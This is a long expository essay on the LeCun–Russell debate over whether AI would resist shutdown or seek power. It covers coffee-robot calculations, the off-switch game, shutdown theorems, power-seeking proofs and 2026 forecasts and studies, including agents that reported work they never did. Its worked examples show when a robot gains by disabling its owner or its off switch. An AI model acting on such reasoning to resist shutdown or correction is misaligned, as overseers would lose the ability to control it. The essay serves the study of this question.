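Dafoe and Russell used an analogy with nuclear engineers to answer a different complaint, that people who warn about AI forget its benefits. They pointed out that engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting about cheap electricity. The analogy answers that complaint but not Ng's objection that it is too early to worry, because nuclear engineers already have reactors to study.

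### Does it distract from present harms?

Zador and LeCun called takeover a distraction largely because they thought it very unlikely, so the label won't persuade anyone who disagrees about that. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a stronger case, because it allows that runaway AI may come one day. It argues that runaway AI would take a scientific advance nobody can anticipate, and that the harm existing AI already causes should come first because people can reduce it now. This is sensible if the advance is far off and the two problems compete for the same money and attention.

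Zador, LeCun and Etzioni stated as fact that concern about rogue AI distracts from other dangers, but they offered no evidence that concern about one danger had reduced work on another. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023) warns only that a focus on rogue superintelligence "could distract" regulators, researchers and the public from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation.

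Russell's examples in the thread weaken the charge against him. He talked about social media feeds built to maximise clicks, a photo-labelling error at Google, and fossil fuel companies that maximise profit. He blamed these present harms on the same mistake that worried him in future machines, a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. Work on that mistake could help with both present and future harms. It would do less about autonomous weapons or lost jobs, where the problem may be that the AI does exactly what its owner wants.

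### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Etzioni proposed replacing speculation with evidence. In "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces with objections, he named four developments that would warn of human-level AI, and called them canaries, after the birds whose deaths warned miners of gas. He wrote that Ng was "entirely correct" until one of these developments occurred, and that people would then have "ample time" to design off switches and decide what AI must never do. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) later proposed a systematic method for choosing such warning signs.

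**Limited Turing tests.** In Alan Turing's test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Etzioni thought that a machine would pass the full test too late to serve as a warning, so he suggested easier versions. When he told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, Alexa couldn't help. He said that a substantive conversation with Alexa on a rich topic would count as a canary, and chatbots now hold such conversations every day. He told Stanford HAI in October 2020 that he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on its reading and maths sections in March 2023. This warning sign has now appeared, so by Etzioni's own rule Ng's remark is no longer entirely correct.

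Etzioni's canary, or early warning sign, would be a program that formulated its own learning problems by choosing the problem, labeling the data and deciding what counts as success. People do this work in machine learning, and the machine only finds the patterns. Etzioni compared this to baby penguins eating fish that their parents have caught and chewed.

Programs now do a good deal of AI research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, says the figure is for August 2026, up from below 1 per cent in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to the same article, Anthropic drew up a list of tasks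 from about 15,000 examples in its internal records, and its own Claude models then judged how far AI had automated each one.

There is some outside evidence too. AP (2026) reported an independent finding by evaluators from the nonprofit METR that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

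Choosing a good research problem and recognising a bad answer still seem harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

Independent tests of whole projects went worse. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and stuck with approaches that weren't working. The human researchers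 rejected both of the agents' papers, though they knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) found something similar across several sciences. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on directions suggested by scientists at American national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records.

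Etzioni wrote in 2020 that machines did not "even remotely" replicate the human ability to identify and frame learning problems. That is no longer true, but people still set the goals and catch many of the mistakes, so the warning sign he proposed has only partly appeared.

**Self-driving cars.** Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, in areas that their operators choose. Etzioni expected limited services like these and excluded them in advance. Only driving at a human level, including in the rare situations that confuse machines, would count as this canary collapsing. Self-driving cars do not yet meet that standard, though they are much closer to it than in 2020.

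**AI doctors.** Etzioni's canary here was a system that could do most of a doctor's work, including interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues. Chatbots now do parts of this, but no AI system does the whole job. This canary could also mislead people into underestimating AI, since laws and insurers may keep a capable system out of hospitals.

One of Etzioni's warning signs has now appeared and another is appearing, so his promise of "ample time" matters more than it did in 2020. That promise depends on how long the warning would be and how long preparation would take, and he estimated neither. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that he chose signs that, by his own account, would appear when human-level AI was getting close. It compares this to funding a disease control agency only after a local epidemic has begun.

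Etzioni also compared preparing for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. But the case for starting early does not depend on tiny probabilities. People buy insurance against fire, which is a small but ordinary risk.

In early 2026 he was still unconvinced that AI agents were anything like a new species. "These are still tools," he told GeekWire, adding that reliable AI was "still a ways off". The integrity failures in *Into the Unknown* support his view on reliability. But an unreliable machine can still be dangerous if people give it enough power.

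### Expert timelines in 2026

The probabilities are now too large to dismiss in that way. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If this happens, the median forecast was a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying the figures gives overall chances of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

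In 2016 only six of Etzioni's 80 fellows expected superintelligence by 2041. His survey is hard to compare with the new one, because his counted people while the new one reports probabilities, and superintelligence is a higher bar than the new survey's. Many of today's experts might still tick "more than 25 years" if he repeated his question. But the new survey gives a one in five chance within 13 years, which is well within the foreseeable future.

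The typical forecast date for human-level AI has moved less than one might expect. More than a decade ago, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts and found a median date of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, though they used a less demanding definition.

On one shorter-term measure, AI soon came close to what the experts expected for the end of 2026. The 2026 panel forecast the length of software task that the best AI system would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the predicted rise had happened with more than seven months of the year left.

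## Why did LeCun and Zador say AI would have no drive to take over?

LeCun had been making this argument for years before the 2019 thread. In September 2015, Jane Wakefield interviewed him for BBC News' *Intelligent Machines* and asked about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears of AI. He replied that people find it hard to imagine an intelligent being without human drives because humans are the only example they know. He said the human brain comes with an instinct for self-preservation, a need for food that leads to a need for power, and a desire to reproduce, but there is "absolutely no reason" to build robots with the same kind of drives.

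One item on that list is an instrumental goal. By LeCun's account, people want power partly because they need to eat. Robots don't eat, but they need electricity, and he didn't explain why that need couldn't lead them to want power too.

LeCun thought machines would probably have some drives. He told Business Insider that AIs would most likely have emotions, which he explained as the effect of instinctive drives and of anticipating rewards, but he saw no reason for them to have self-preservation instincts or jealousy.

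Russell replied in Maureen Dowd's *Vanity Fair* article about Musk, which Fortune (2017) recommended that March. He called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false". A machine with any goal has a reason to preserve itself, he said, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun later complained that Russell had called him stupid. Russell hadn't used that word, but his remarks could be read that way.

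LeCun and Russell meant different things by self-preservation. LeCun meant an instinct that has to come from evolution or an engineer, while Russell meant something a machine could conclude it needed when working out how to do its job.

*Scientific American* published LeCun and Zador's article on 26 September 2019. LeCun shared it on Facebook with a quotation saying that intelligence no more creates a drive for domination than horns do. Olds raised instrumental convergence, Russell supported him with a small mathematical model of a coffee-fetching robot, and Bengio asked LeCun for a response. LeCun then pasted in the *Vanity Fair* passage and insisted that he did understand the argument. Pace tidied the formatting and corrected some typos in his copy of the discussion, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and offered to make changes if any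 participant asked.

### The argument from evolution

In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador asked why an AI would want to take over the world, and answered that it wouldn't. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means but not the goal.
2. Living things pursue survival because natural selection built it into them as an instinct. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence was also a route to dominance, so people tend to confuse the two.
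3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to develop a survival instinct.
4. Their intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people give them.
5. An AI system will therefore not want to take over, and people greatly overestimate the danger that one will do so by accident.

Russell's side didn't dispute the first step, that intelligence doesn't bring goals with it, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom found the idea worrying because it means that being intelligent doesn't give a system good goals.

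The argument goes wrong between the third step and the fifth, because the absence of natural selection doesn't rule out other sources of self-preservation. A machine's goal can also give it a reason to survive, as Omohundro explained in 2008 and Russell repeated in *Vanity Fair* two years before the article. LeCun and Zador didn't mention this possibility, although LeCun knew of it.

LeCun and Zador were arguing mainly against science fiction. Their examples were HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence network that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Many people fear that a clever enough machine will start to crave power, and the article answers them well. But Russell had never said that intelligence brings such a craving. In the thread he pointed out that his coffee robot had no hatred, emotions or survival instinct, so saying that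 nobody needs to build those in did not answer him.

LeCun replied that Russell was the one missing the point by arguing that "emotions of survival" would inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour, though Russell had just denied that emotions had anything to do with it.

The article's own example of a safe goal shows how a robot could have a reason to survive without a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador cited Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Suppose a robot in a care home obeys this law perfectly. It sees that a resident is about to fall just as a technician reaches for its off switch. If the robot lets him press it, the resident will come to harm through the robot's inaction. The law therefore gives the robot a reason to stop him, even though nobody gave it a wish to live.

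LeCun and Zador ended by predicting that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a third world war, the robots would stay under human command. That would require much more than the absence of a drive to dominate, because a machine without that drive could still do things its owners never ordered if it were pursuing a badly chosen goal.

### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

LeCun and Zador used other intelligent animals to show that intelligence doesn't always come with a drive for dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. The females don't seek dominance, while the males sometimes fight over females. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and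 added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

Nobody supposes that bull elephants fight because they are more intelligent than females, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference between the sexes. LeCun and Zador gave no evidence for their remark about people, but the elephant example is enough to support the first step of their argument.

The animal examples are much less useful for judging whether AI would resist being switched off. They show intelligence without a drive to dominate, but not without self-preservation. A female elephant with no interest in ruling the herd will still run from a lion, and LeCun and Zador themselves wrote that even the simplest organisms have survival instincts. Even without a drive to dominate, a machine with a drive to preserve itself would be a problem for anyone trying to switch it off.

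The elephant example does support LeCun and Zador on another point. In the films they criticised, a machine that wants to survive goes on to seek control of everyone else. Female elephants want to survive but don't seek such control, so a machine would need a reason beyond self-preservation to take over, such as a belief that people would otherwise stop it.

The males fit LeCun and Zador's argument less well. According to the article, bulls fight for dominance because winning leads to mating. Evolution could have made the bulls aggressive without their understanding this. But dominance still appears where it helps to get something else, as Russell's argument would lead one to expect. Whether a machine would seek power then depends on whether power would help it achieve its objective.

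### Why would the objective reward power?

People choose what an AI system is built to pursue, so LeCun and Zador fairly ask why anyone would choose an objective that rewards seizing power. Part of the answer is that an objective can reward seizing power without mentioning it. Olds gave the example of a generally intelligent AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He wrote that it would resist being shut down and try to become more powerful unless people took special measures to counteract this.

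Suppose such a program starts with $10,000 and makes a 5 per cent return in a year. If its score is its total profit in dollars, it earns 500 points. With control of $1 million it would earn 50,000, so it has a reason to get hold of other people's accounts, even though nobody wrote "take control of more money" into the objective. If its score is the percentage return instead, it gets 5 points either way and gains nothing from a bigger account, though it might still gain from faster computers or private information.

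This example supports both sides. A harmless-looking objective can reward a grab for resources, as Russell's side argued, but LeCun and Zador were right that this depends on which objective people choose, and that some choices are much safer than others. The article didn't explain how to recognise a safe objective in advance. In the thread, LeCun proposed safeguards and ways of correcting an objective after something goes wrong.

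### Are instrumental goals weaker than built-in ones?

LeCun also addressed Russell's claim directly in the thread, writing that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else anyone could explain why solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate each other.

If this is right, a machine might have a reason to stay on and hardly ever act on it. But in a machine that maximises a score, an instrumental goal matters only as much as it adds to the expected score. For example, a hospital robot might earn 100 points for delivering medicine. If a nurse tells it to shut down on the way and it obeys, it can't deliver and scores zero. If it carries on, it has a 90 per cent chance of delivering, so its expected score is 90. Its designers could add a penalty for ignoring a nurse, but the robot would obey only if the penalty were more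 than 90 points. With a penalty of 20 points, carrying on would still score 70, so the robot would carry on, while a penalty of 200 would bring that score down to −110, so it would obey.

Instrumental goals aren't always weak in people, either. Nobody has an instinct to inject insulin, but a person with diabetes may do it more reliably than she eats lunch. LeCun himself relied on instrumental goals in the same thread when he explained that laws keep people in line by giving them subgoals such as "don't steal".

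A simpler explanation for why orangutans don't seek dominance is that they live alone and have little to gain from ruling others, so Russell's argument wouldn't predict that they would try. LeCun and Zador's own article reported that male orangutans sometimes fight when they do have something to gain.

A better case for LeCun's view is that real creatures often fail to follow through on their plans. Many people know that paying into a pension would serve their goals, and still don't do it. If AI systems were just as bad at following through, they would often fail to achieve their instrumental goals. But engineers are trying to build systems that carry out long plans, because those are more useful, so this protection would shrink as the engineers succeeded.

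### Self-preservation learned from human writing

LeCun was still making the evolutionary argument in 2023, when he told the BBC that AI would not take over the world and called the idea "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. By then the most prominent AI systems were learning from human writing and could pick up self-preservation from it, a possibility neither side had raised in 2019.

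A language model learns by predicting the next words in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Some of that text describes people begging for their lives, hiding from their enemies or fighting back when cornered, and some describes fictional computers locking their crews out of the ship. A model that is good at predicting such passages can also produce them. If someone tells it that it will be shut down, resistance is one plausible continuation. Developers then train their models further, which may weaken or strengthen this tendency.

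Russell took up this idea at a summit in New Delhi in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he said a survival instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat.

This is a different argument from the one Russell made in 2019. He stressed then that a machine would need no survival instinct to protect itself, only a goal and a plan for reaching it. Now he was describing something like an instinct, copied from people. The 2019 argument would apply even to a machine that had learned nothing from human writing, provided it planned ahead and could do more for its goal by staying on. The new argument applies only to systems that learn from people, but they might resist shutdown even when staying on would do nothing for their task. A better objective might remove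 the problem Russell described in 2019 but leave this one, which would call for different training data or further training to remove the habit.

Both arguments could be true, but evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. The new argument is also closer to the fear LeCun had been dismissing since 2015, that machines would have human drives. He had said there was no reason to build such drives in, but engineers may have done so unintentionally, because AI systems learn from the writing of people who evolved by natural selection, even though the systems themselves didn't. That writing can include the stories of HAL and Skynet, which LeCun and Zador blamed for misleading the public.

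The main objection is that a model can imitate a survival instinct without having one. In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), Amanda Gefter compared chatbots to improvising actors, who go along with whatever scene they are given. A commentator, chorrocks, calls a similar idea the "training data hypothesis" in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*. Under this hypothesis, a model placed in a situation where it could resist its makers supplies the ending expected from over a century of fiction about machines that do. Russell agrees about where the behaviour comes from, but on this view there is no drive behind it.

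In July 2025, Hinton told an audience in London that AI systems "want to survive like we do". When Gefter also asked him whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct, he gave the older argument that survival is a subgoal of whatever goals people give it. That argument could be true of a machine that doesn't want anything in the way people do, so it doesn't support what he said in London.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Gefter that people don't behave as Hinton's argument assumes, since someone sent for coffee doesn't start gathering all the world's resources. That is true, but people also care about their friends, their reputations and their free time, and a machine built only to fetch coffee would not. She added that nobody worries about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, trying to avoid being switched off. But Sora is a poor test of the argument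 because it makes clips on request and doesn't plan how to deal with people.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, went further, arguing that a system can care about its survival only if, like a living body, it has to keep itself going and could fail. A cell dies if it stops regulating what passes through its membrane, but a chatbot isn't harmed by writing the wrong words. Gefter concluded from this that self-preservation has to be the core goal and can't be a subgoal.

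Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but Gefter's conclusion doesn't follow if self-preservation just means acting to keep running. A chess program protects its queen without caring about it, and sacrifices the queen when that helps it win. A machine could protect its power supply in the same way.

Mitchell herself conceded to Gefter that if people let AI systems loose with access to their bank accounts, the results could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". An agent that copies itself to another server has the same effect whether it is following a familiar story or protecting a goal. The difference matters more for prevention. An agent that is only following a script should resist much less often once the dramatic cues are removed from its instructions, whereas one protecting a goal should keep resisting even with no villain or deadline, as long as being switched off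 would stop it from achieving the goal.

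## Does a robot told to fetch coffee have a reason to stop people switching it off?

A robot built only to maximise its chance of delivering coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, but the reason can be very weak. Russell made the case in the 2019 thread *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, using a toy Markov decision process. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A person nearby has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot would necessarily press the button, and that nobody could address this point because it was just mathematics.

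He gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and p is the probability that the person switches the robot off before it gets there. The robot's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves her alone and 1 if it presses the button, assuming that pressing loses no points and always works. With p = 0.01, the optimal policy is to press, because 1 is more than 0.99. Pressing would still be optimal if the risk were one in a million, since leaving her alone would score 0.999999.

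"However small" is true only if pressing the button doesn't lower the robot's score. Suppose pressing it loses c points, perhaps because the detour lets the coffee cool. The robot then scores 1 − c if it presses the button and 1 − p if it leaves her alone, so it should press only when p is greater than c. With a 1 per cent risk and a loss of 0.02, pressing scores 0.98 and leaving her alone scores 0.99, so the robot doesn't press. Nearly everything a real robot does takes some time or energy, so it would ignore small enough risks. Russell's remark in *Vanity Fair* that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered" is therefore true in his model but in almost no other case.

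Even so, as Russell said, the robot's only reason to act against the person is its goal of fetching the coffee. Harming her doesn't lower its score unless somebody designs the score that way, which LeCun proposed doing.

### Retaliation and the force field

Zador asked who had decided that switching off the human was the optimal solution. He wrote that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is a considerable risk, because humans will retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots.

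The model can easily include this objection. Suppose that an attack on the person fails with probability 0.3, and that a failed attack means no coffee. Attacking is then worth 0.7, far less than the 0.99 for leaving her alone. Attacking is the better choice only if it is less likely to fail than she is to press the switch. If the chance of her pressing it is 1 per cent, the robot would need a method that works more than 99 per cent of the time.

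Russell answered sarcastically that 2 + 2 apparently doesn't equal 4, because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. He had only said what was optimal in the MDP he defined, and Zador had changed it. His defence of the mathematics is fair, but he was using the example to explain why people should worry about real machines, whose attacks can fail.

Zador also wrote that an omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch, so killing all humans would be optimal in practically no scenario. In the model, a perfect force field that carries no penalty scores 1, the same as the button. If violence lowers the score even slightly, the force field scores higher. Zador was right that Russell's argument gives the robot no reason to prefer killing to gentler methods.

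Nobody can switch off a robot whose switch is behind an impenetrable force field, as in Zador's example. Russell replied that this was "also one of the things we are trying to avoid". The example therefore supports Russell's claim that the robot has a reason to prevent shutdown, even though the robot harms no one.

Zador later compared the problem to finding two numbers that add up to 4. He likened the killer coffee robot to choosing 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one. The comparison works well against the films that he and LeCun had criticised, but less well against Russell, because many of the more natural solutions also keep the robot running. Some are harmless, such as walking faster or asking the person to wait until the coffee is ready, and if that brought p down to zero, it would score as well as pressing the button.

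### After the coffee arrives

LeCun's first reply to the coffee example was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and then "You can turn it off." This is correct in Russell's MDP, where no reward is left to earn after the delivery, so staying on and shutting down are both worth zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which takes the danger seriously, agrees that survival is useful in this example only for as long as it takes to fetch a coffee. It presents systems with broad goals as a greater concern, because they would have reasons to survive over much longer periods.

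A robot would probably be bought to fetch more than one coffee, so suppose it earns a point for each coffee it delivers, one every morning for 100 mornings. Each morning there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner switches it off for good before the coffee is ready. If the robot does nothing to prevent this, its expected score is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 points. The table compares this with an attempt to disable the owner on the first morning.

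| What the robot does | One coffee | 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the owner alone | 0.99 | about 63 |
| Disables her at no cost or risk | 1 | 100 |
| Tries to disable her, with a 30% chance of failure | 0.7 | 70 |

Repeating the task changes the answer to Zador as well as to LeCun. A 30 per cent chance of failure easily deters a robot with one coffee to fetch, but not one with 100. With these numbers, attacking becomes the better policy once the job lasts at least 75 mornings. Stronger deterrence would still work on the robot with 100 coffees to fetch, since an attack with a 50 per cent chance of failure would be worth only 50 coffees.

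Designers could try to keep LeCun's answer true by making every morning a separate task, so that the robot's score never includes tomorrow's coffee. The robot would then have no reason to resist being switched off after each delivery, but it would also have no reason to order more beans when the last bag was nearly empty. People want machines that plan ahead, and planning ahead gives the robot a reason to keep running until tomorrow.

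*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies a similar case with simulated learning agents. An agent called the child earns rewards that an overseer, the mother, can interrupt. The child can give up one step's reward to switch her off, after which nobody interrupts it again. In the training world, the child does better by keeping her on only if the reward for care is at least about 82 per cent of the reward it earns for itself. When its own reward was set well above what that limit allows and the mother could stop it, the child frequently switched her off in all five training runs. It almost never switched her off when she corrected it instead of stopping it.

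### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy was to change the robot's goal. Three years before the thread, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth colleague studied a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The paper cites a 2015 interview with LeCun as an example of the opposing view.

The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. Only the person knows how much the action is worth to her.

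Suppose the robot is thinking of throwing out some old boxes from her garage. There is a 60 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10 points to her, and a 40 per cent chance that they hold family letters, in which case throwing them out loses her 20.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
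- If it waits, she lets it clear the rubbish and stops it from destroying the letters, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person decides rationally, the robot can do no better than to wait and leave the switch alone. Waiting is strictly better than the alternatives whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her. They compared this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

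In Russell's coffee MDP, the person stops the robot with a fixed probability, so the robot learns nothing from being stopped about whether the coffee was a good idea. In the garage example, the robot lets the owner decide only because her decision depends on what is in the boxes. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

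Waiting no longer helps when the robot is certain. If it is sure that the boxes are rubbish, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that she presses the switch by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.5, and the robot has the same reason to bypass her as the coffee robot had.

Bengio told LeCun in the thread that he liked how Russell used uncertainty, because a machine should act conservatively and avoid actions that might hurt people. Russell suggested that machines should be "minimally invasive", leaving alone anything whose value to people is unclear. That rule would apply to the boxes even if the owner were away and nobody could reach the switch.

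Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a person who makes mistakes sends the machine signals about her preferences. They found that uncertainty about what she wants is necessary, but not always enough, for the machine to leave its off switch alone.

### When an uncertain robot would stop deferring

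Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, since the car knows fairly well what it should do and the child would be a poor judge of whether it was doing it.

How many mistakes the robot should tolerate from the owner of the garage depends on how sure it is that the boxes are rubbish. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is in the boxes. Waiting is then worth 6 − 14e, so the robot should still wait even if she is wrong 40 per cent of the time. But if it is 99 per cent sure that the boxes are rubbish, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It should then act without asking her if she is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time, as many careful people are.

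For beliefs that follow a bell curve, the paper gives the benefit of waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules its best guess. E[π′] measures how much more willing she becomes to allow an action as its true value rises. The robot waits if Δ is positive, which requires that her decisions respond to what is good for her and that the robot is uncertain enough to benefit from them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

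Wrong starting beliefs are a more serious problem. If the designers never imagined that anyone kept letters in a garage, the robot may give that possibility no probability. It will then be certain that the boxes are rubbish and have no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident robot would be difficult to correct. But a robot that doubts too much is of little use. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the facts, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

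They also pointed out that the game makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, open the boxes and judge for itself, with an error rate of 1 per cent compared with her 5 per cent. Its own inspection would be worth 5.86 and asking her 5.3, so it would disable the switch.

A robot that keeps learning what its owner wants could lose its reason to leave the off switch alone, because the more it learns, the less it gains by asking her. This does no harm if it has learned correctly. But if it is confident and wrong, it loses that reason just when she needs to switch it off. Russell's proposal therefore depends on the robot staying uncertain about the right things.

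Even a well-meaning machine may have reason to act without giving a rational person the chance to stop it, if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. New code on the old version crashes her computer and loses 5 points. Suppose that matching code earns 3 points and old code on the new version loses 1. If the assistant always asks before running the code, she has to decide without knowing which code it has, and the average result is 0.5. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which happens half the time, the average rises to 1.25, because she now knows that any code it asks about is new.

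In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result. Under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop its shutdown button being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after that. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replied that the theorem leaves out what people say. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also have a reason to obey it. This is the same argument as in the off-switch game, and it works only for agents that care what people want, so it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which Russell imagined as not caring.

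Thornley and others have also tried to remove the incentive without relying on uncertainty, by training agents to have preferences only between futures of equal length. Such a robot could prefer fetching 100 coffees to fetching 90 over the same 100 mornings, but would not prefer operating for 100 mornings to operating for 50. Agents trained this way did well in small grid worlds where they collected coins. Thorstad objects that the training makes them perform worse. If an agent can press a button to get enough time to reach a second coin, it chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers.

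### What Turner and colleagues proved

Instrumental convergence is a claim about almost all goals, not just fetching coffee. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do across many goals. They wanted to clarify the dispute between people who shared Russell's worry and sceptics such as LeCun and Zador.

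A simple example of their method is a robot that must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, on in the kitchen, or on in the garden. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 points can be assigned to these states in six different orders, each of which is a reward function. Being off gets the 3 points in two of them, so staying on is optimal for the other four. If there were nine places to go instead of two, staying on would be optimal for nine in every ten reward functions. This is true even if nobody gives the robot a preference for being on, because it is on in most of the possible end states.

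The theorems extend this counting to larger environments. They also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in that state, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, since the agent can only get that one state's reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

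Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, this usually means avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

The result depends on the assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and its policy is optimal. The agent must also look ahead. If the kitchen and the garden both lie beyond a hallway, an agent that considers only its next reward compares the hallway with being off, and each is equally likely to be better. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, but people don't choose an AI system's objective that way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to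 specify a good one.

They went further in their discussion than in their proofs. They wrote that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjectured, without proving it, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their results cover any way of making decisions that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. But the results still rest on counting possible settings, and don't show which ones engineers will choose.

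### Do the proofs say anything about a real agent?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

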